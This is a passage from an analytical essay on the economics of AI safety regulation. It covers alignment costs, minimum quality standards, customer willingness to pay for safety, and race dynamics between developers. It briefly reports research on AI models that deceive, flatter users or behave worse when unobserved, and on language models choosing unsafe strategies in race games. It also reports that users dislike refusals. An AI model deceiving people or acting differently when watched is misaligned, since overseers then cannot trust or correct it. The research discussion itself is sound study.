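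Whether the alignment tax is sometimes negative depends partly on how one measures it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which made them both less harmful and more useful. Anthropic found in 2022 that such training improved large models, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. One commenter replied that the raters were rewarding both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that rewarding only helpfulness would probably have produced even more capable models. Another pointed out that alignment work has a cost whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere.

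These objections matter because the alignment-subsidy argument concerns only the safety work that developers have no commercial reason to do. The tax on that work can be high even when the average tax is low.

### What a small tax does to the subsidy

If B's compliance cost falls from 30 to 1, A's gain from the bar falls to at most 1, however much better A is at safety. If a law had required filters as effective as Anthropic's earlier version, which needed 24% more computing, a rival without filters would have faced a large increase in its running costs. With the newer version, the same law would hardly affect the rival's prices.

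The bar gives the safer developer the greatest advantage when it is expensive to meet, but a cheaper requirement would be much easier to impose. Customers would lose less, developers would have less reason to lobby against the law or evade it, and a regulator would worry less about keeping useful products off the market.

A regulator could tighten its requirements as safety became easier to achieve, but this would give the safer developer a new advantage only if it were also better at meeting the new requirements. A low alignment tax may also make some requirements unnecessary. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add to their existing training and doesn't reduce general abilities.

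### When safety methods spread

Sun and colleagues compared methods rather than companies, but their measurements show how much the performance loss could differ between two developers. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the loss from existing methods ranged from less than 1 point to 9 points. A developer who chose badly could lose more than ten times as much performance as one who chose well. However, researchers have published these methods, so a developer who is behind on safety can read the comparison and choose one that lowers performance only slightly.

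Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* explains that a company at the frontier of AI capabilities has to spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. Companies further behind should be able to learn from the leaders and skip much of this expense. If safety research works the same way, rivals pay only to copy the methods that the safest developer paid to discover.

AI can now do some of the discovery too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single processor.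 A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that significantly reduced the models' general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten problems, and their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. At $4 an hour, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computing for training. Chen and colleagues have also published their code.

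A further experiment is closer to a real developer's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If the safety bar were 65% on this audit, a developer with little experience might reach it within days.

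Laggards may not be able to catch up completely. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the experiment covered only ten problems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice, leaving a developer who relied on it wrongly confident that its model was safe.

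An experienced developer may therefore keep its advantage on problems that are hard to measure, but a regulator would also find it hard to test for them. Where there is a good test, automated researchers can use it as a target, and B's compliance cost falls. Without one, A's greater skill may make its system safer, but the bar doesn't reward it. This is probably the most serious objection to the claim that a safety bar will reward skill for long.

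The spread of cheap safety methods may still benefit the public, but without a bar this isn't guaranteed. The group Modeling Cooperation uses the safety-performance tradeoff model, which it turned into an interactive tool with Robert Trager, to illustrate the problem. The model plots the highest performance that companies can achieve at each level of safety. If researchers share a safety breakthrough with every company, each can build a safer system with the same performance. But competition pushes companies to build more capable systems instead and accept as much risk as before. The risk they take on for the extra performance can cancel out the breakthrough's safety benefit.

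When companies are already building the most capable systems they can, however, risk falls because they have no practical way to turn the breakthrough into more performance. A safety bar could have a similar effect on companies that can still improve performance, because it would keep them from going below a set level of safety. B might then catch up with A at almost no cost while both systems became safer.

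### Large developers and newcomers

Some compliance costs have little to do with how safe a system is. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that requiring licences for advanced AI could place a disproportionate burden on developers with fewer resources. This could leave the market to a handful of wealthy companies and hinder useful safety research. The brief raises many of the same concerns about audits and compulsory disclosure.

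In the worked example, an equal charge for outside testing made no difference because A and B had equal budgets. But if testing costs every developer $5 million, it takes 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year and 10% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. If the small company has the safer system, the charge could cancel out the advantage it would otherwise gain from the bar.

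How much a safety requirement disadvantages small developers depends on which costs are fixed. A filter that needs 1% more computing costs a small developer less than a large one, because the small developer has fewer requests to check. But a small developer might need to test its filter as much as a large one does. Anthropic's new classifiers went through more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break them, which at $150 an hour would come to about $255,000. That sum is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but it could matter to a company that only adapts someone else's. Lawyers, security and reports would add to the cost.

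The usual reply is that legal duties can grow with a developer's size or with the capability of its system. Anthropic's proposed framework, for example, exempts smaller companies. But the two approaches affect competition differently, because a small company can have a very capable system.

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study what happens when a newcomer faces lighter scrutiny than an established company. In their model, each company labels some of its training examples with the answer that performs best and the rest with the safest answer, then fits a simple statistical model to all of them. Since the two kinds of answer differ, training for safety reduces performance. The established company has to be safer than the newcomer to avoid damage to its reputation, partly because regulators and the public watch it more closely. The researchers calculate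 how many examples the newcomer needs to match the established company's performance.

They found that a newcomer with limited data and no safety requirement could match an established company with unlimited data, because more data cannot remove the performance that the established company gives up for safety. When the established company's data is also limited, the newcomer's advantage appears only once the established company has enough of it. With a value for language models from earlier research, there is then a range in which the newcomer needs only about 7% more data to match a 10% increase in the established company's data. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs almost no more.

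The newcomer's advantage shrinks as its safety requirement approaches the established company's. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the gap between the two requirements as the extra performance a company with unlimited data would lose by meeting the stricter one. Halving this gap multiplies the number of examples the newcomer needs by nearly 8 at first, and by about 15 once the gap is smaller. The advantage also shrinks when safety and performance require similar answers, so lighter scrutiny should help newcomers less if the alignment tax is low.

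Lighter scrutiny thus makes the market more competitive by letting newcomers be less safe, which the researchers describe as a race to the bottom for safety. This is the reverse of an alignment subsidy. The model is very simple. It assumes that all customers choose the best-performing system, and it considers only whether a newcomer can enter the market, not whether it survives there. Still, it shows why exempting small companies could defeat the purpose of a safety bar. The newcomer in the model succeeds by matching the established company's performance, at which point a bar based on capability would treat both systems alike.

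Holding newcomers to the same standard as established developers removes one way for them to break into a concentrated market. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, concentration is not necessarily bad for safety, because a developer with an overwhelming lead can be careful without being overtaken. But the model leaves out other effects of monopoly, such as higher prices.

A regulator could reduce the conflict by setting the same safety bar for all systems of a given capability and either charging small developers less for the tests or paying for the tests itself. Small developers would still have to pay to make their systems safe, but the price of the tests would no longer put them at a disadvantage to larger developers.

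## What customers pay for safety, and what a common bar does to it

In the main cases of the worked example, A had no safety premium to lose. If A earns a large enough one, a common bar can leave A worse off.

Suppose the safety premium is worth as much to A as 15 units of capability. A's system has a capability of 80 but competes as if it had 95, so A trails B's 100 by only 5. The government then sets a bar at A's level of safety. Meeting it lowers B's capability by 10, to 90. Customers now see that both systems pass the same test, so A's premium disappears. A competes at 80 and trails by 10. By the earlier formula, the change in A's lead is 10 − 15 − 0 = −5, so the bar hurts the safer developer.

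Leaving aside A's own extra costs, this happens whenever the premium A loses is larger than B's compliance cost. If some customers stayed loyal and A lost only 7 of its premium of 15, it would gain 3 from the same bar. The spread of cheap safety methods makes a loss more likely, because it lowers B's compliance cost without necessarily lowering the premium A could lose.

Economists have studied rules that ban products below a set quality, which they call minimum quality standards, since the 1970s. The results of this research depend heavily on whether buyers can judge quality themselves.

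### When buyers can already see quality

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, models firms that choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. If two products are equally good, customers buy the cheaper one, so the sellers undercut each other. The firms therefore earn more when one sells a good product at a high price and the other sells a worse product at a low price.

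A minimum standard set between the two firms' quality levels forces the low-quality firm to improve. The high-quality firm already complies, but it improves too, to set itself apart from its rival. It can't fully restore the old gap, so the products end up closer in quality, price competition increases, and prices fall relative to quality. Customers gain, but the high-quality seller's profit falls, according to Garella's summary of Ronnen's theorems in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (2003). The low-quality seller's profit rises if the standard is not too high.

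A firm can gain from a rule that forces it to spend money, even though it could have improved its product voluntarily. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, attribute this to commitment. The law commits the firm to higher quality, and its rival has to plan around that. In Ronnen's model, the rival responds by moving further upmarket, which leaves the low-quality firm more room.

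This is close to the reverse of an alignment subsidy. But in many of these models both firms have the same costs, so neither is better at producing quality. Garella's own model is nearer to the case of A and B, because one firm can improve quality more cheaply than the other. Its customers also care about brand and design, so they do not all switch to whichever firm offers slightly better value.

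In one of Garella's examples, quality costs the weaker firm twice as much as it costs the better one, and the regulator sets the standard halfway between their qualities. Garella's formulas then give these results:

| | Without the standard | With the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Better firm's quality | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Weaker firm's quality | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Better firm's market share | 83% | 53% |
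| Average quality of products sold | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The better firm pays for quality up front and recovers the money through sales. Once its rival catches up, the better firm has fewer customers, so it cuts its quality. Its profit falls by more than half, and the weaker firm's profit rises. Average quality also falls, since most customers had been buying the better product. If AI developers behaved like this, a bar could make the average system in use less safe.

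A stricter bar can instead reduce competition. If the regulator demands more safety than even the better firm would have chosen, the weaker firm may leave the market because it can't cover its costs, which gives the better firm a monopoly. So a very high bar may help the safer developer even if a moderate one would hurt it.

The results also depend on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumes that firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. A mild standard then reduces total welfare, and Napel and Oldehaver show that both firms' profits fall. This model may fit AI when computing is scarce, since developers must then decide in advance how many customers they can serve. Ronnen's model seems to fit better when developers have spare computing and compete on price.

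The effect of a standard also depends on the type of cost. Ronnen assumes that quality raises only fixed costs. Napel and Oldehaver note that if quality also raises the cost of each unit sold, a standard can widen the gap between the products instead of narrowing it. AI safety involves both types, because a developer pays for alignment training once but pays to run a filter on every request.

### When buyers cannot see quality

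The older theory, set out in Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), concerns markets such as medicine, where sellers know how good they are and buyers do not. All sellers then receive the same price, which reflects average quality. The best sellers could earn more elsewhere, so they leave, and average quality falls.

The blog Healthcare Economist works through a simple version in which sellers' quality is spread evenly from zero up to that of the best seller still willing to sell at the current price. If the best seller's quality is 0.6, the average is 0.3. A standard that removes everyone below 0.2 raises the average to 0.4. Buyers will then pay more, so some of the better sellers return. But a standard that is too strict removes so many sellers that the loss of supply outweighs the gain in quality. Leland also expects an industry that sets its own standard to set it too high,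 so there is reason for caution if leading AI developers help write the safety standard.

Later work qualifies this argument. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees that good products tend to be driven out when buyers can't see quality, but finds that a standard may or may not be worth having. Leland's case for licensing is weaker when better sellers have lower costs, not higher ones, which is roughly what a negative alignment tax would mean.

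If buyers cannot see safety, the objection based on the lost premium fails. A had no premium to lose, so it starts at 80 against B's 100 and ends at 80 against 90, which cuts B's lead by 10. Buyers may also be more willing to buy from both developers, because they no longer have to worry about getting a very unsafe system.

*Minimum Quality Standards and consumers' information* (Garella and Petrakis, 2004) models this second effect. Some buyers judge each product correctly, while others mistake it for a bad one. A standard raises the worst quality that the mistaken buyers can imagine, so demand rises. Both firms then invest more in quality, charge more and earn higher profits. The model shows how a bar could make safety profitable, but because its two firms are identical and gain equally, it doesn't explain how a bar could make safety more profitable for A than for B.

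Which company gains depends on which one buyers doubted beforehand. In another version of Garella's 2003 model, buyers know the quality of an established firm but are unsure about a newcomer. Even a standard that both firms already exceed reassures buyers about the newcomer, and the established firm responds by lowering its quality. Garella (2006), in *"Innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards*, likewise finds that such a standard can reduce the leading firm's incentive to invest in research. If A is a trusted company and B an unknown one, passing the test gives B some of the credibility that A spent years building. If A is the unknown company and its system is safe, the bar helps A.

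A safety bar can also be harder to combine with competition when buyers can't tell how safe products are. In *The Minimum Safety Standard, Consumers' Information, and Competition*, Marette (2007) models two firms that can each spend more to raise the chance that their products are safe. The best standard leaves both firms in business if buyers can tell safe products from dangerous ones, but usually leaves only one if they can't, because only a monopoly earns enough to pay for compliance.

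A regulator could preserve some of A's premium by publishing test scores as well as passes. Customers could then see whether A had done more than the law required. If they could see only that A had passed, A would have less reason to exceed the bar.

### Why customers might pay for safety

This matters only if customers pay, or could come to pay, a premium for safety. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, one reason for a premium is that businesses that build products on an AI model are harmed by its accidents. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

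In the model, accidents add *b / n^β* to an agency's cost per sale, where *n* is the amount of safety training, *b* is the accident costs that training can reduce, and β describes how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, four times as much training halves this cost. A safer AI system is therefore worth more to the agency, and its supplier can charge a higher fee.

The supplier captures only part of that gain because it negotiates with each agency separately and splits the benefit with it. When this leads the supplier to do too little safety training, the agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more, but they never do because each negotiates alone.

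Tsoy also examines minimum safety levels, both for the supplier's model and for the products built on it. Neither reduces total investment in safety, and both can raise it if strict enough to bind. But very strict minimums reduce profits so much that agencies may refuse to use the model or its supplier may leave the market. Tsoy's main economic model has one supplier and identical agencies, so it cannot show whether a safer supplier would gain an advantage over a less safe one. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm people other than the agencies.

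Alignment windfalls are most likely where customers notice failures quickly. Elicit, for example, makes an AI research assistant for people whose reputations depend on its answers, so making those answers truthful also makes the product valuable.

Anthropic has promoted a broader hope, which it calls a "race to the top." In this race, a company shows that it can compete at the frontier while taking safety seriously, customers, staff and regulators reward it, and its rivals then have to become safer too. The race depends on a premium for safety, but it would also remove that premium. Once B has copied A's safety work, customers have no more reason to prefer A than they would under a common bar. A would therefore lose its premium either way, although a voluntary race might let it keep its lead for longer.

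Will Rinehart of AEI argues that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, called the Petri audit score the first alignment metric that the company could work to raise step by step.

The better audit results of 2025 are good evidence that alignment can improve in a competitive market, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. The tools also got better, and some developers may have cared about safety for other reasons. Rinehart himself sees no guarantee that the trend will continue as models become much more capable.

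A year earlier, in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Adler (2025) argued that competitive pressure would not stop every developer from acting unsafely. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as a practice that spread to other companies, yet Meta took 17 months longer to publish one. Adler therefore wants minimum practices for every frontier developer in addition to a race to the top.

The two positions are compatible. If customers pay well for safety, the average developer may become safer without a bar, and a bar may take away the safest developer's premium. If customers pay little, the safest developer has little to lose from a bar, but developers also have little reason to compete on safety.

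### What surveys and experiments show

Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% rated Anthropic's Claude more trustworthy than ChatGPT, and 66% rated it more trustworthy than Google's Gemini. Yet only 7% of users chose Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Trust may matter to these customers, but it has not outweighed their other reasons for choosing an assistant.

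Reputation also spreads slowly. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use, though part of the gap may arise because people who trust Claude are more likely to try it. Either way, many potential customers do not see the quality that its users report, so this market looks more like Leland's than Ronnen's.

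Even daily use reveals only some kinds of safety. A customer soon notices that a model invents facts, but would have to rely on experts to learn that it would help a stranger attack a power grid, or that it behaves worse when nobody is watching.

Zou also ran an experiment in which users chose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and features. They were willing to pay most, about $11.20 a month, to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. This shows that people will pay for some protections, but the ones offered concerned privacy and advertising. A similar experiment could measure what people would pay for safety by offering two equally capable assistants with different test results.

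*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something for an AI service, but trust was not significantly related to how much they would pay. If this held for trust in a particular developer, a reputation for safety would increase that developer's market share without letting it charge more. But the finding is about trust in AI generally, so it does not show that customers would choose the safer of two products.

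Customers often dislike the safeguards they notice most. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested several ways for a chatbot to handle requests that it should not fully carry out. Users reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial help. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that adding a short explanation to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. But people who received refusals, even with explanations, were still slightly less satisfied overall than people whose assistant never refused. The premium for this part of safety may well be negative. If so, a common bar would help A, because B would also have to adopt safeguards that its customers dislike.

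People support safety more when they think as citizens than as customers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between AI policies that differed in several respects. Making safety the objective raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points on average, though the effect ranged from about 1 to 22 points across countries. None of these people had to give up a better product or pay a higher bill. Still, the contrast with buying behaviour makes sense, because a single customer who pays for a safer model barely changes the risk to society, while a law that binds everyone could change it a lot.

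### Anthropic against OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic has done more than any other developer to present itself as careful, so its commercial rise in 2026 looks like evidence for a safety premium. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the lead in May, with 41% against OpenAI's 39%. By August, Anthropic had 43.5% and OpenAI 39.7% (方, 2026, *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*).

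But customers had other reasons to choose Anthropic, most obviously coding. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, nearly five times its overall share. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, 70% of it with two companies. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, puts all business spending on AI at $177 billion in its report *2026* (2026). Ramp's figures don't distinguish companies that chose Claude because it writes good code from those that chose it for safety.

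The August data reported by 方 show that Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the text that businesses paid to process and 11.4% of their spending. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of the text and 23% of the spending. Fable 5's customers therefore paid about twice as much per unit of text as Sol's. They evidently valued something about the model, but the figures do not separate safety from ability. Fable 5 still earned less overall than Sol, and *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) describes its success as smaller than expected. Begeek adds that businesses switch easily between models according to performance, price and restrictions on data, but does not list safety among the reasons.

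Computing supply may also matter. A developer that runs short of computing power has to limit customers' use or raise prices, and some customers will then switch to a rival regardless of how safe they think it is. Market shares can therefore shift because one company has built more data centres than another.

The lead also depends on what one counts. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that among 162 businesses that named their main platform for building AI agents, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Revenue is even harder to interpret, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, as Kharazian (2026) calculates from Ramp's data in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. If a few of these businesses switched coding models, they could change the totals more than thousands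 of smaller companies that cared about safety could.

The same August data offer slight evidence against a general safety premium. The share of businesses paying xAI, the exception in the 2025 alignment audits, rose from about 3.1% to 4.0% in one month. That share grew much faster than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though from a far smaller base.

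## How developers react to the bar

In the worked example, capability was whatever a developer could buy with the budget left after paying for safety. But developers also choose how large a step in capability to attempt and how much risk to accept. A safety bar can change those choices, which may undo some of its benefit.

### Safer methods and larger steps

Risk compensation means taking more risk elsewhere because a safety measure has made an activity safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of driving and other activities found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

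A simple model shows how the same thing could happen with AI. A developer first sees how much safety work exists, including research that others have published, and then chooses how capable a system to build. If *S* is the safety work and *C* is the capability, then

*chance of avoiding a disaster = e^(−C/S)*

The developer gets nothing if there is a disaster and *C + k* if there isn't, where *C* is its capability and *k* is what its position would be worth if it built nothing. One more unit of capability raises the disaster-free payoff by a fraction 1/(*C + k*) and lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster by a fraction 1/*S*. The developer does best when the two fractions are equal, at *C = S − k*.

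Suppose *k* is 10. With 20 units of safety work, the developer chooses a capability of 10 and accepts a 39% risk of disaster. If safety work doubles and the developer keeps capability at 10, the risk falls to 22%. But the developer's best choice is now a capability of 30, which raises the risk to 53%. Its expected payoff rises from about 12 to 19, but anyone who would suffer from the disaster without sharing in the profits is worse off than before.

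| Case | Safety work | Capability | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 39% |
| More safety work, same capability | 40 | 10 | 22% |
| More safety work, developer chooses freely | 40 | 30 | 53% |
| More safety work, bar rises with capability | 40 | 8.9 | 20% |

A bar that required 40 units of safety work from every developer, whatever it was building, could therefore backfire. In the last row, the bar instead requires 4.5 units of safety work for each unit of capability. Better safety methods still let the developer build a more capable system, but the risk stays at about 20%, which is a good reason to tie the safety bar to capability.

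Such a bar would probably rise in steps, like the levels in OpenAI's framework. Between two steps, the requirement stays the same while capability grows, so developers have a reason to build systems with capabilities just below the next step.

The size of the effect depends on how much the developer is holding back for safety. When aeroplanes were extremely dangerous, few people flew, so few died in crashes. Making them safe enough for ordinary travel led to more crashes in total, and only later improvements made each flight very safe. Airlines have little to gain by using those later improvements to fly more recklessly, since flying as fast as possible would save passengers only a little time.

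The effect disappears, as in Modeling Cooperation's illustration, when developers already build the most capable systems they can. This was arguably true of the industry for years, but it is less true now that OpenAI and Anthropic have held back models over safety concerns. If Anthropic is waiting for better protections before it releases a model, better protections will bring the release forward. That may be reasonable, but it means that some of the safety gain will be used to release a more capable model sooner.

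A developer that overestimates its safety work can end up building a riskier system. If the developer at the starting point thinks this work is twice as effective as it is, it chooses a capability of 30 instead of 10, and the true risk is 78%. A test that unsafe systems can pass might encourage this mistake, while a good test could correct it and lead the developer to choose a lower capability.

### Developers who fall behind

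The model above has only one developer. When a developer has rivals, its willingness to take risks may also depend on its position in the race, which a safety bar is meant to change.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this with people recruited online. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Each person played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps.

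Unsafe also paid more in the short run. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

The winner, but not the losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

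People chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose it less often at 90%. The rate was 64% in a version with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later. People who had picked riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it next roughly doubled. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

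That second finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a repeat experiment is needed to confirm them.

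If falling behind does make developers more reckless, then the more the alignment subsidy helps A, the more risks B may take. In the case where B must spend 30 to comply, the bar moves B from 20 ahead of A to 10 behind. B could then try to catch up by taking risks the test doesn't cover, such as monitoring its unreleased models less carefully, spending less on protecting them from theft, or moving risky work to a country without the bar.

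The stronger finding, that players copied their opponents, supports having a bar. It fits Barnes's argument that a shared standard reduces the pressure to cut corners, whether or not A gains an advantage.

A few hundred people playing a game for small sums are a poor guide to how large companies behave, because companies have boards, investors, reputations and more than one rival. The game also had no safety test. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on other people.

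Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, and the models' choices varied widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The best predictor of what a model would do also varied between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

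In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the researchers told it to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in these races, regardless of its position.

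It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from another family. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same situation differently. The results therefore can't confirm the human findings, and they are even weaker evidence about companies. They might matter more if companies let AI agents make development decisions, but someone would still have to test the particular agent.

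### Slowing unsafe developers or speeding up safe ones

A safety bar helps safer developers by holding back the others. Another approach is to reward safe developers directly and leave everyone else alone. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model of a similar race, where developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

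An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. When the prize for winning is large, the outcome depends almost entirely on these two numbers. A group of unsafe developers gets its prizes *s* times as fast but keeps only a fraction 1 − *p* of them. The group as a whole is therefore better off being safe if (1 − *p*)*s* is less than 1, or

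*p > 1 − 1/s*

Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread by itself, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one. The condition for that is

*p > 1 − 1/(3s)*

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, recklessness hurts developers so much that safe development spreads without any help. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Below 33%, developers are better off taking the risk. Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses, so if disasters also hurt the public, safety becomes worthwhile for society at a risk below 33%.

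They then let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Doing so also slows the safe developer somewhat. In the middle range this punishment generally reduced unsafe development, and stronger punishment reduced it more. It sometimes worked even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target.

Safe developers could instead speed each other up by sharing knowledge or staff. This helped only when the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost, and it worked better than punishment only when the giver lost a lot of speed and the recipient gained far more. Rewards also allow free-riding, because a safe developer that accepts help but never gives any always does better than one that gives it.

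Below the lower threshold, punishment that was efficient enough suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they found that rewards didn't cause it. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's risk is unknown, and that punishment may work better once the risk is clearly high.

A mandatory safety test is closer to the punishment, since it delays unsafe developers. But A doesn't have to give up speed to punish B, because the government does it. Delay also seems to matter more than fines in the model. When Han and colleagues added a chance of catching unsafe developers and taking away their earnings for that round, their results stayed the same. In a short race for a large prize, the earnings along the way hardly matter. A bar that keeps a system off the market until it passes should therefore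 influence a developer more than a fine the developer can pay out of revenue.

### Pacing the frontier

Developers may also react to risk by slowing down together. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation in November. Several rivals welcomed the first essay, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

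Whether pacing suits the leader depends on what happens to its lead. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front. But *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that voluntary restraint can work differently.

In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Neither firm cares about harm to anyone else.

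The firms can settle into a pattern of pacing, in which the leader races to some distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. The leader chooses that distance based on the risk and the size of its lead. The follower races the whole time. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at the threshold's speed. If the threshold starts too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth.

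Which pattern is possible depends on the rate α at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability and the rate β at which they shrink with its rival's. If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing from a level start on the threshold. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't. If it is between the two, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

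In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The rate of disaster is 0.9, which falls between them, so both patterns are possible. The leader starts on the threshold with a small lead. If it races at once, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit it earns at the start. If it slows down until the rival draws level, and the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. But if the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader gets about 0.370, according to the paper's formulas.

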